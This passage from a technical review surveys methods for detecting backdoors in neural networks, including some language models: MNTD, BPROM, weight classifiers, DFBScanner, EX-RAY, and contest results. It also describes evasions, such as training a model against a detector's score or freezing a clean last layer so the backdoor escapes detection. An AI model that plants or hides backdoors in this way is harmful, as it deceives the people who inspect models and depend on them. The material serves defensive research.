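Ordinary photographs would make poor queries, since clean and backdoored models give nearly the same answers to them. MNTD therefore adjusts the queries and the classifier together. It looks for the queries *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ and the classifier weights θ that minimise

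Σᵢ *L*(META(*R*(*f*ᵢ); θ), *b*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is the *i*-th reference model, *b*ᵢ is 1 if that model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean, and *L* is the cross-entropy penalty. The queries start as random noise. Gradient descent then adjusts their pixels to separate the two groups of models. This calculation needs the weights of the reference models, which the inspector has. The suspect model only has to answer the ten finished queries.

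In the digit experiment, the tuned queries contained small local patterns, perhaps because most of the reference triggers were small patches. With untuned queries, the AUC fell by as much as 30%. Text models require more than queries. Gradient descent cannot adjust words, so MNTD tunes the lists of numbers that represent them, and the inspector needs access to the part of the model that receives those lists.

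Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on handwritten digits, photographs, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. They used opaque triggers for all five tasks and faint overlays for all but the reviews. Each of these nine tests had 256 clean and 256 backdoored models to classify. With ten queries, MNTD's average AUC was 0.97, and its lowest was 0.89, for film reviews.

Training the classifier on clean models alone, so that it flags anything unusual, requires no guess about the attack. This version was almost perfect on electricity records but no better than guessing on film reviews and on digits with faint overlays, which shows that the backdoored training examples matter.

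### Unfamiliar attacks

The random attacks are also based on a guess about what attackers do. Every backdoored reference model was trained on poisoned data and has a single target class and a trigger that fits the formula. A classifier that recognised only such backdoors would have much the same weakness as searching for the trigger. Xu and colleagues therefore tested MNTD on backdoors that differed from those in the reference models in several ways.

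| Unfamiliar feature | AUC, digits | AUC, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Five trigger shapes that cover many more pixels | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| All-to-all backdoor | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Parameter attack | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Latent attack | 0.99 | 0.93 |

In the parameter attack, the attacker computes a pattern that strongly affects a finished model, then retrains the model to respond to that pattern. In the latent attack, the backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model for a task the attacker anticipated.

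The result for all-to-all backdoors is the most impressive, because no reference model had more than one target. The tests are weaker evidence about unfamiliar triggers, because all of the new triggers were still fixed patterns that replaced some pixels. The jumbo formula would produce them if its masks could take any shape. None of the tests used a photo filter or image warping as the trigger.

MNTD was less accurate on unfamiliar network designs. Xu and colleagues trained 640 reference models of five designs to tell dogs from cats, then tested the classifier on models of a sixth. They repeated this with each of the six designs held out, and the AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. They had far fewer reference models of each design than in the main experiments, which may explain part of the drop.

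An attacker who has a copy of the classifier and its queries can defeat MNTD by adding the detector's score to the training loss, so that the model learns to keep its backdoor while appearing clean. In the experiments, such models always evaded detection, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. The defender can counter this by giving META fixed random weights, tuning only the queries, and drawing new weights for each batch of suspect models. The attacker can then train only against a different version of the detector. Under attack, this version had an average AUC of 0.89 over the nine tests, with a low of 0.76.

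### Reducing the number of reference models

For handwritten digits, each reference model took about 12 seconds to train, and the whole preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card. MNTD then scored a suspect model in 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. It saves time overall only if the inspector has more than about 860 digit classifiers to check. With 256 reference models, which still gave good results, the threshold falls below 60. MNTD can therefore save time for someone who checks many models for the same task, such as the operator of a model-sharing site, but not for a customer with only one to check.

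*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes BPROM, a detector that needs about 20 reference models. It uses visual prompting, which makes a trained model do a new task without changing its weights. For example, if the suspect model classifies traffic signs, the inspector shrinks photographs of other objects, puts a border of coloured noise around them, and adjusts the border until the model tends to answer "stop" for aeroplanes, "yield" for birds, and so on.

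This should be harder with a backdoored model. The shortcut that Neural Cleanse looks for puts the target class next to every other class, which distorts the boundaries between classes that the border has to use. In one experiment, backdoored photograph classifiers reached 33% accuracy on the new task when the backdoor had one target class and 24% when it had two.

BPROM uses more than the accuracy to detect a backdoor. The inspector trains ten clean and ten backdoored reference models, finds a border for each, and records their answers to a set of bordered pictures. A standard classifier learns from these answers to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The inspector then finds a border for the suspect model by trying many and keeping those that work best, which requires only queries. Finally, the inspector gives the suspect model's answers to the classifier.

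Huang and colleagues trained the classifier on backdoors triggered by simple patches and tested it on eight kinds of attack, including one that slightly warps the whole image. The tests used 30 clean and 30 backdoored models. The average AUC was 1.00 for photographs and 0.98 for traffic signs. These results are better evidence than MNTD's tests that a learned detector can recognise a kind of trigger it wasn't trained on. Preparing 20 reference models of a common design, ResNet-18, took 4.8 hours. With only two reference models, the AUC for one attack on photographs fell to 0.67.

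The small number is possible because BPROM assumes more than MNTD does. It relies on the same shortcut as Neural Cleanse, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with all-to-all backdoors. Its results also varied with the attacker's methods. The AUC was 1.00 when the attacker put a faint overlay on 20% of the training photographs, but only 0.61 when the overlay was on 5%, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

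### Statistics of the weights

An inspector who has the weights can examine a network without querying it. A network stores its weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers, typically one or two for each layer. Reese and colleagues describe how one TrojAI team summarised each tensor with statistics such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the median and the standard deviation. The team also used norms, which measure a tensor's overall size. For example, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a 2 × 2 tensor with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5.

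Singular values measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The same small tensor multiplies one part of its input by 3 and the other by 4, so its singular values are 4 and 3. The team gave all these numbers to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the fifth layer's norm is above a certain value.

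*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average norms of clean and backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI's eleventh round overlapped so much that no threshold on them did better than guessing. This contradicted the expectation that backdoored models would have larger norms because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that used the norm of every tensor separately still classified 64% of new models correctly, so the norms contained some information about the backdoor. This is a small but clear example of the advantage that supporters claim for learning, which is that a classifier can use patterns nobody predicted. However, the classifier does not give the inspector a reason for its verdict.

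### A linear detector

Huster and colleagues went further and used the weights themselves. They treated each model as a long list of numbers and asked whether a simple weighted sum could separate the clean lists from the backdoored ones. Their detector is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a backdoor as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* · *w* + *c*))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *a* is a list of coefficients that the detector learns, *a* · *w* is the sum of each weight times its coefficient, and *c* is a constant. If *a* · *w* + *c* is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 3, the probability is about 0.95.

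Many models have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, too many to fit a coefficient for each. The researchers therefore train a small classifier on each tensor and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers best predict whether held-out models are backdoored. Without this step, a table of 20 million word-related weights could crowd out a tensor of 64 weights that carries more information. The researchers then test every weight in the chosen tensors as a detector on its own. A weight that is usually higher in backdoored models might have an AUC of 0.9, and one that is usually lower might have an AUC of 0.1. Both are useful, so the researchers keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.

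For models fine-tuned from a public base model, the detector subtracts the base model's weights. If a weight is 0.500 in the base model, 0.501 in a clean copy and 0.508 in a backdoored one, subtraction leaves 0.001 and 0.008. Subtraction alone should make no difference to a linear detector, because it shifts every model by the same amount. It helps when the detector also divides each tensor by its standard deviation, which puts the changes in different models on a common scale. In the question-answering round, the AUC was 0.97 with subtraction and 0.90 without it.

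The table shows the AUC for the layer statistics and the linear detector in the rounds for which results are available.

| TrojAI round | Layer statistics | Linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | | 0.99 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
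| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | |

A large part of the case for weight analysis is that it has worked on many kinds of models. A trigger search needs a new design for each kind of input, whereas Huster and colleagues ran the same program on images, text and game-playing agents. In most rounds, computing the layer statistics for all the models together took less than an hour. The exception was round 13, where the team used many more features and the computation took 34 hours.

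The scores were less reliable as probabilities. In round 18, the detector based on layer statistics had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time, so some of its confident answers must have been wrong.

### Why the order of hidden units matters

The linear detector compares the same position in every model, such as the 500th weight of the third tensor. This makes sense for copies of one base model, but it can fail for models trained from scratch because hidden units, the calculating elements between a network's input and output, have no natural order.

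For example, a network could have one input *x* and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies *x* by 2, the second multiplies it by −1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 3 times the first unit's value plus 4 times the second's. For *x* = 1 the units have values 2 and 0, so the output is 6. For *x* = −1 they have values 0 and 1, so the output is 4.

Swapping the two units changes the input weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the output weights from (3, 4) to (4, 3). For *x* = 1, the units now have values 0 and 2, and the output is 0 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 6, as before. The two networks give the same output for every input, yet no weight in one matches the weight in the same position in the other. Training from random starting values is equally likely to produce either order, and a layer with ten hidden units has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

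Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both networks then have input weights (−1, 2) and output weights (3, 4). In a large tensor, the sorted list describes the distribution of weights in fine detail. If a backdoor requires a few unusually large weights, they appear at the end of the list whichever units they belong to.

Sorting also discards information about which input weight goes with which output weight. A network with input weights (2, −1) and output weights (4, 3) has the same sorted tensors as the other two, but its output for *x* = 1 is 8. Sorting is therefore worthwhile only when the original order is mostly noise, as the AUCs below suggest.

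| Models | Training | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | From scratch | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, photographs in 10 classes | From scratch | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, photographs in 100 classes | From scratch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | From scratch | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI round 11 | Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI round 11 | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.80 |
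| Vision transformer, TrojAI round 11 | Fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The models trained from scratch come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest whose organisers designed the backdoors to evade detection. On three of the four tests, the detector worked only after sorting. Sorting made the results worse for fine-tuned models, whose hidden units mostly keep the order of the base model. Some models trained from scratch did not need sorting. Without it, the detector was already perfect on the models with 100 classes and did very well on the game-playing agents of round 14, which the testers had also trained from scratch.

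Sorting can also help with unfamiliar triggers. Huster and colleagues trained 400 models on small pictures of clothing and gave the backdoored ones either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. When they trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it.

Another TrojAI team built a classifier whose output cannot depend on the order of the units, because it uses quantities such as sums and sums of squares, which stay the same however the numbers are arranged. Reese and colleagues report that this classifier had an AUC of 0.80 on malware detectors when given the raw weights, compared with 0.67 when given histograms of them. But ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights required more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card has.

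### Looking only at the last layer

A classifier's last layer turns an image's features into a score for each class:

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h*(*x*) + *b*ᵢ

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of features, and *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the weights and the constant, or bias, for class *i*. Suppose a trigger changes the features by δ. For the target class *t* to beat another class *j*, the model needs

(*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*(*x*) + (*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ) · δ + (*b*ₜ − *b*ⱼ) > 0

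The first term usually favours the correct class, so the other two must outweigh it. Training can do this by making the target's weights respond more strongly to δ or by raising the target's bias. Either change may leave a trace in the last layer, whatever the trigger looks like.

An earlier test from a TrojAI team looked for a class whose last-layer weights had an unusually large sum. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that this test works for some attacks and network designs but not for others. In some models the average weight is normal and the bias is high, while in others only the spread of the weights is unusual. The paper's detector, DFBScanner, therefore has a set of 62 measures, such as the mean, the norm, the bias and the angle between one class's weights and the other classes' weights. It selects a combination of these for each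 dataset and network design, and averages them into a score for every class.

DFBScanner compares these scores with the average scores of clean models. If the two sets of scores differ too much, it flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the target. It never runs the model, and it takes about one millisecond on an ordinary processor.

In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, DFBScanner caught 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.95%. In a larger test on 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it caught the same share but wrongly flagged 16 clean models, or 4.2%. The second false positive rate is the more reliable estimate because it comes from more clean models.

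The millisecond covers only the inspection. Yu and colleagues used another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the measures and set the thresholds. They also tested DFBScanner without any labelled models, on groups in which nearly all models were clean. It compared the models in each group and flagged those that stood out. With three backdoored models per group, it caught 51 of 54 and flagged no clean ones. This would suit a site that hosts many similar models, but a customer with a single model would have nothing to compare it with.

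An attacker can evade DFBScanner by copying the last layer from a clean model and keeping it fixed while planting the backdoor. Against this evasion, it caught only 12% of the backdoored photograph classifiers and 2.5% of the traffic-sign classifiers. The evasion lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 2 to 3 points, which a customer might not notice.

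### Too few examples

All these detectors depend on suitable reference models, which take time to train. Huster and colleagues found that the linear detector generally needs about 50 models of the same design. Training that many takes about eight hours of computing if each model takes ten minutes, and 50 days if each takes a day.

A detector trained on too few reference models overfits, learning accidental differences between its examples. TrojAI's ninth round had 210 training models, but they covered three language tasks and three network designs for each. The linear detector needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations, so each classifier had only about 23 models to train on, and many did poorly.

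Twenty-three models are too few because some weights would separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by chance. Suppose that 12 of the models are clean and 11 have backdoors, and that a certain weight has nothing to do with backdoors. The chance that this weight is higher in every backdoored model than in every clean one, or lower in every one, is about 1 in 676,000. A model with 100 million weights would therefore have about 150 such weights, which would classify these 23 models perfectly but be useless on new ones. With 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, the expected number of such weights is far below one.

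Huster and colleagues added the round's test models to the training set, making it about four times as large. Every classifier then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. The extra examples helped, but 0.77 is still well below the results in most other rounds.

### Changes of task and design

A larger collection of training models does not help if they differ too much from the models being tested. In round 13, the training and test models had different triggers and came from different distributions, and the linear detector's AUC was 0.52. The detector had done well on the clothing models, where only the trigger changed, so it seems to work despite some differences but not others, and nobody has worked out which ones make it fail.

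Even without such a shift, most learned detectors work only on the kind of model they were trained on. The linear detector needs tensors of the same size in the same places. Guo and colleagues point out that MNTD's classifier accepts only model descriptions of a fixed size. Ten queries give 100 numbers for a ten-class model but 430 for a model that classifies 43 types of traffic sign. They contrast MNTD with another query-based method, which also works on networks with a different depth or number of units. Reese and colleagues note that some model designs show traces of a backdoor more clearly than others, and that compressing a model can change its weights in ways that hide a backdoor or resemble one.

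### The effect of model size

Weight analysis also tends to become less accurate as models grow. Reese and colleagues report an experiment in which a team used larger and larger models while keeping the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, and detection accuracy fell. They attribute this to a large model's ability to spread the backdoor over many weights. If a trigger must raise the target's score by 10, ten contributing weights would each have to add 1, but a thousand would each need to add only 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between models.

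On this account, the important factor is spare capacity, meaning how much larger the model is than its task requires. A small model that needs all its weights for a hard task has little capacity left for a backdoor. The ninth TrojAI round offers some support. On question answering, the round's hardest task, the linear detector did better on the simpler designs, DistilBERT and Electra, than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that organisations could make backdoors easier to detect by choosing models no larger than they need.

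The evidence for a general rule is mixed. Overfitting could explain part of the decline, because larger models also have more features and a detector needs more examples to handle them. DFBScanner showed a different pattern. On small photographs, it caught every backdoor in ResNet-18 and GoogleNet, two fairly large designs, but only 66% of those in a simple network with six convolutional layers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the simple network's extra layers near the output, which spread out changes that would otherwise be concentrated in the last layer.

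## What a recovered trigger proves

A trigger search gives the inspector a pattern that other people can test. How much the pattern proves depends on what the inspector says about it. Suppose a search of a traffic-sign classifier returns a small yellow smudge that makes the model read stop signs as speed limits. The inspector could make four claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

- A small pattern changes the model's answer.
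- Someone planted this weakness.
- The smudge is the attacker's own trigger.
- A person can recognise what the smudge shows.

Testing the model can confirm only that the recovered pattern works as a trigger. Showing that someone planted the weakness requires knowing how the model was trained. Only the attacker knows the original trigger, and testing the model can't show whether people would recognize the pattern.

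### Checking that the pattern works

The inspector should test the pattern on images that the search did not use, because a search can fit a pattern to the few images it has. In TrojAI's fourth round, the testers supplied only two to five clean images, compared with 10 to 20 before. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran a search called Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) on that round's models. ABS probes a network's internal units for likely target classes, then looks for a trigger. When it looked for patches, it wrongly flagged 355 of the round's 504 clean models. With so few images, it could easily find patterns that worked on all of them.

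The inspector also needs a control, since covering part of a traffic sign may confuse a model whatever the cover looks like. Reese and colleagues compared patches optimised by a search with patches of the same size that were black, filled with random noise, or copied from an unfamiliar traffic sign. When the patches were small and placed on the sign, the noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always changed fewer than 10% of answers. Black patches sometimes changed more, but the optimised patches changed the most.

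Finally, the pattern has to be small, because a large enough one can change any model's answer.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Models trained without a backdoor also have working triggers. Liu and colleagues describe one for a public classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels makes this model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, a kind of small songbird. The patch contains what look like a junco's eyes and beak. The model relies on such features to tell the two birds apart, so adding them to the corner of a picture is often enough to mislead it.

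In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) systematically searched 56 downloaded models for natural triggers like those in 20 published backdoor attacks. The models had been trained normally, and most were image classifiers. The researchers found at least one trigger in every model and 315 in total. Existing scanners, built for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

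Some of these triggers worked as well as planted ones. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer for 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. A planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6%. In a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of the test reviews. An inspector could not tell from the size or success rate of these triggers that they were natural.

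The total of 315 depends partly on how much freedom the search had, since some triggers are small programs that compute a different pattern and position for each image. The patch and the word are stronger evidence because each is a single fixed pattern.

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability without reference to intent, because an attacker with a copy of the model can find and use a natural trigger without poisoning anything. Liu and colleagues think intent matters. They argue that a developer does not deserve blame for a model that confuses similar birds, and that a customer can keep using such a model with care but should reject one that someone has sabotaged. Natural triggers may also be harder to remove. In a small experiment with five clean and five backdoored models, retraining against the recovered patterns raised the average size of the smallest natural trigger from 26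 to 60 pixels, and that of the planted trigger from 19 to 97.

### How often natural triggers mislead detectors

For each round, TrojAI's testers took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified as backdoored. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models, including 36 of 252 in round 5. The other three rounds had only one or two each.

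Reese and colleagues did not establish that the listed models contained natural triggers. In some rounds, the testers had given these models more adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust) than other clean models. In round 5, half of the listed models were trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. The detectors may simply have performed poorly on models trained on that dataset.

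A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. The testers searched clean and backdoored models for patches that covered 5% to 15% of the sign, about the size of the round's planted triggers, and repeated each search five times. Some searches of backdoored models found the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, and none worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

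This suggests that an inspector could recognise planted triggers by their high success rate, but the ImageNet patch worked on 93.8% of images without having been planted. The round 11 models had some adversarial training, which may have made strong natural triggers rarer. A success-rate threshold that works for one collection of models may therefore fail for another.

Natural triggers can also be part of the scene or the conditions in which an image was taken. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of satellite photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could hide a base from it by building a pitch. To look for such weaknesses, the researchers trained a classifier on more than a million satellite images and tested whether its errors depended on the time of day, the month, the cloud cover or the location. They divided each difference in error rate by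 its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors.

They tried hundreds of time windows and reported the largest difference, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is less certain, because photographs taken at that hour may differ in other ways, such as where they come from. A higher error rate is also much less useful to an attacker than a trigger that produces a chosen answer. The programme has even less evidence for large language models, because its study of "natural trojans" measured how these models responded to triggers that researchers had planted.

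### Comparing the features

EX-RAY separates planted from natural triggers by the features they change. A natural trigger should change the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes, as the junco's beak does. A planted trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, should change features unrelated to the difference between a stop sign and a speed limit sign. EX-RAY needs another method, such as ABS, Neural Cleanse or K-Arm, to find the trigger first.

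Suppose that a search has found a trigger that turns images of class V into class T. EX-RAY splits the network at a late layer, so that *g* turns an image into features and *h* turns the features into an answer. It then looks for a mask *M*, which gives each feature a number between 0 and 1. For an image *x*ᵥ of class V and an image *x*ₜ of class T, the mask must satisfy

*h*(*M* · *g*(*x*ᵥ) + (1 − *M*) · *g*(*x*ₜ)) = V

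*h*(*M* · *g*(*x*ₜ) + (1 − *M*) · *g*(*x*ᵥ)) = T

The answer must become V when the program copies the marked features from the V image into the T image (upper line), and T when it copies them from the T image into the V image (lower line). The program starts with every feature marked, since exchanging all the features must exchange the answers. It then uses gradient descent to shrink the mask as much as possible while both conditions still hold.

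EX-RAY computes this mask twice. The class mask, *M*₁, compares clean images of V with clean images of T. The trigger mask, *M*₂, compares images of V with the same images after the trigger has changed them. EX-RAY dismisses the trigger as natural if

Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > 0.8 × min(Σ*M*₁, Σ*M*₂)

The left side measures how much the masks overlap, and the right side is 80% of the size of the smaller mask. For example, a network with five features might have a class mask of (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger mask of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8) overlaps with it by 1.8, which is above the threshold of 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, so EX-RAY rejects the trigger. A trigger mask of (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) overlaps by only 0.2, below the threshold of 1.6, so EX-RAY keeps the trigger and flags the model.

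The masks are only approximate, so the program also tests each one in the other's place. If both masks still exchange the answers for more than 80% of images, it dismisses the trigger even when the overlap is small. It treats a model as clean only if it can dismiss every trigger the search found.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can hide features of V instead of adding features of T. In one clean model, masks that only had to turn V into T had only one feature in common, which would have made a natural trigger look planted. Masks that had to work in both directions overlapped substantially.

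### What EX-RAY gains and loses

Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the triggers that ABS found in three rounds of TrojAI. In the table, each arrow points from the result for ABS alone to the result with EX-RAY.

| Round and trigger | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, patches | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% |
| 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 63% → 87% |
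| 3, patches | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70% → 87% |
| 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
| 4, patches | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44% → 86% |
| 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53% → 81% |

The improvement is real but smaller than the last column suggests. The researchers set ABS to search for fairly large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors, which also made it flag many clean models. Most of the models were clean, so a method that flags few models scores well. In the round 4 patch test, calling every model clean would have been right 78% of the time, only eight percentage points below EX-RAY.

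The results on NIST's hidden test models are more convincing, because AUC does not depend on the share of clean models. Adding EX-RAY raised ABS's AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3, and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

EX-RAY helps most when a search raises many false alarms. With Neural Cleanse, it cut the number of clean round 2 models wrongly flagged from 332 to 73, out of 552, but the number of backdoored models caught also fell, from 180 to 127. It raised the accuracy of another TrojAI team's detector, already 86%, by only two percentage points.

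It can also help a search catch more backdoors, since the inspector can allow larger triggers and use EX-RAY to remove the natural ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested this on two attacks with large triggers in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, the published version of the EX-RAY paper. In a composite attack, the trigger is a second object or person in the picture. In a reflection attack, it is the faint reflection of another image, as in a photograph taken through a window. Each test below used 20 clean and 20 backdoored classifiers of small photographs, and the ABS reflection figures cover three versions of the attack.

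| Search | Composite attack | Reflection attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 60% → 75% | 50% → 68% |
| K-Arm | 55% → 75% | 58% → 73% |
| ABS | 58% → 85% | 55–65% → 80–85% |

One face recogniser had a composite backdoor that made it label pictures of Barbara Bush and George H. W. Bush together as "George W. Bush". ABS returned a noisy patch for this model and an equally noisy one for a clean model, and a person could not have told which patch came from which model. EX-RAY kept the patch from the backdoored model and rejected the other. An inspector can therefore have good evidence of a planted backdoor without being able to recognise the trigger.

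Two errors in the TrojAI tests show the limits of EX-RAY. In one clean model, two traffic signs looked so alike that almost any small change could turn one into the other. The recovered pattern did not resemble the features that distinguish the signs, so EX-RAY wrongly kept it as a trigger. In a backdoored model, two signs differed mainly in border color, one red and the other white. The planted trigger was a red polygon, and EX-RAY mistook it for the difference in borders and dismissed it.

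An attacker can cause the second kind of error deliberately by planting a trigger that resembles a natural one. The closer the resemblance, the harder it is to tell from the model whether anyone planted the trigger. Liu and colleagues planted backdoors with the target class "dog", using a piece of a dog picture as the trigger, and trained ten models for each trigger size. EX-RAY detected all ten when the piece had 80 or 120 pixels, eight when it had 160, and five when it had 200, about a fifth of the image. However, the largest piece made even clean models classify 70% of images as dogs, so planting the backdoor gained the attacker little.

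A trigger that EX-RAY classifies as natural rather than injected still works, so it matters to a customer who is worried about attacks, even though one who is worried about the supplier's honesty can ignore it.

### The attacker's own trigger

Even if someone did plant the weakness, the recovered pattern may not be the one they used, because a backdoored model often responds to many approximations of its trigger. Only researchers who know the original trigger can check whether the pattern matches it. Reese and colleagues checked the small patches that worked on more than 80% of images in the backdoored models of round 11. When the search started from a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the attacker's target class, and most of those looked like the original trigger. When it started from a class without one, 18% led to the target of a planted trigger.

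In one case, a patch on a sign had the same effect as the photo filter planted as the trigger, though they look nothing alike. A search of a language model can likewise return a working phrase that differs from the original. The recovered pattern is therefore better evidence of the output the attacker wanted than of the input the attacker would use. People told to watch for that pattern may miss the real trigger.

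### Whether people can recognise the trigger

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a contest, held for a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, to make recovered triggers recognisable. Contestants worked on the same ImageNet classifier, which had 16 planted triggers. Four were patches, four were styles that redraw the whole picture in a texture such as jaguar fur, and eight were natural features, such as a fork anywhere in the photograph.

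The contestants knew 12 of the triggers and had to produce ten pictures or captions for each. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best of nine methods in an earlier study had scored 49%.

One entry, Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), came from a team that also worked on TrojAI. It starts with an ordinary trigger search, adjusted so that the pattern does not simply resemble the target class. An image-captioning step then describes the pattern in words. Finally, a diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures, uses the description to redraw the pattern. Reese and colleagues report the results.

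| Trigger | Kind | Attack success rate | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | 93% | 92% |
| Smiley | Patch | 96% | 82% |
| Green star | Patch | 98% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92% | 17% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | 37% | 88% |
| Fork | Natural feature | 31% | 85% |
| Doughnut | Natural feature | 43% | 76% |
| Apple | Natural feature | 39% | 3% |
| Jellybeans | Style | 96% | 27% |
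| Jaguar | Style | 98% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 5% |
| Wood grain | Style | 82% | 5% |

On average, people recognised patch triggers 59% of the time, natural-feature triggers 63% of the time and style triggers 12.5% of the time, which for styles is no better than guessing. The triggers people recognised most often were not the ones that worked most often. The elephant-skin style worked every time, but only 5% of people recognised it. The fork worked on less than a third of images, and 85% of people recognised it.

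Some of the pictures were misleading. The 3% for the apple is well below chance, so the pictures probably led people to choose another option. For the jaguar style, the caption described a dog standing in grass. The target class was a dog breed, so the search probably recovered features of the target instead of the trigger.

FEUD averaged 45% overall, the second highest among the entries. RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the model, scored highest and set a new record for the benchmark. The organisers also kept four of the natural-feature triggers secret (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) and let contestants use any method to guess them.

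| Entry | What it produces | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generated patches | 4 | |
| TextCAVs | Lists of words | 4 | |
| FEUD | Redrawn patches with captions | 3 | Basket |
| Prototype Generation | Images optimised for the target class | 3 | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Copy-and-paste attacks | 1 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

A contestant mistakenly identified boxing gloves as the trigger for the target class "punching bag". The contestant had probably found a natural association instead of the planted one.

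Both entries that guessed all four compared the backdoored classifier with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranks words by how much more strongly the backdoored model responds to them than a clean ImageNet model does. An inspector without a trusted model for the same task could not make this comparison.

The contest was also easier than a real inspection. The people choosing among eight options knew that one was right, and the contestants could adjust their methods to the 12 known triggers. According to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, the researchers chose objects that the public would easily recognise, which an attacker has no reason to do.

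Recognizing an object in a recovered trigger is still useful because it gives the inspector something new to test. An inspector who sees a fork in the blurry pixels can collect ordinary photographs of forks and check how the model classifies them. If the fork changes the classification, the inspector has found a trigger that works without editing the image.

### When the search finds nothing

A single pattern that works on new images shows that a model has a weakness. Ruling out any weakness would require testing every pattern an attacker might choose, but searches cover only certain kinds of trigger, up to a certain size, and stop after a limited time.

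Raising the size limit does not solve the problem. The planted patches in TrojAI's second round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set the limit for ABS at 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. With a lower limit, ABS flagged fewer clean models but could not reconstruct the largest triggers in full.

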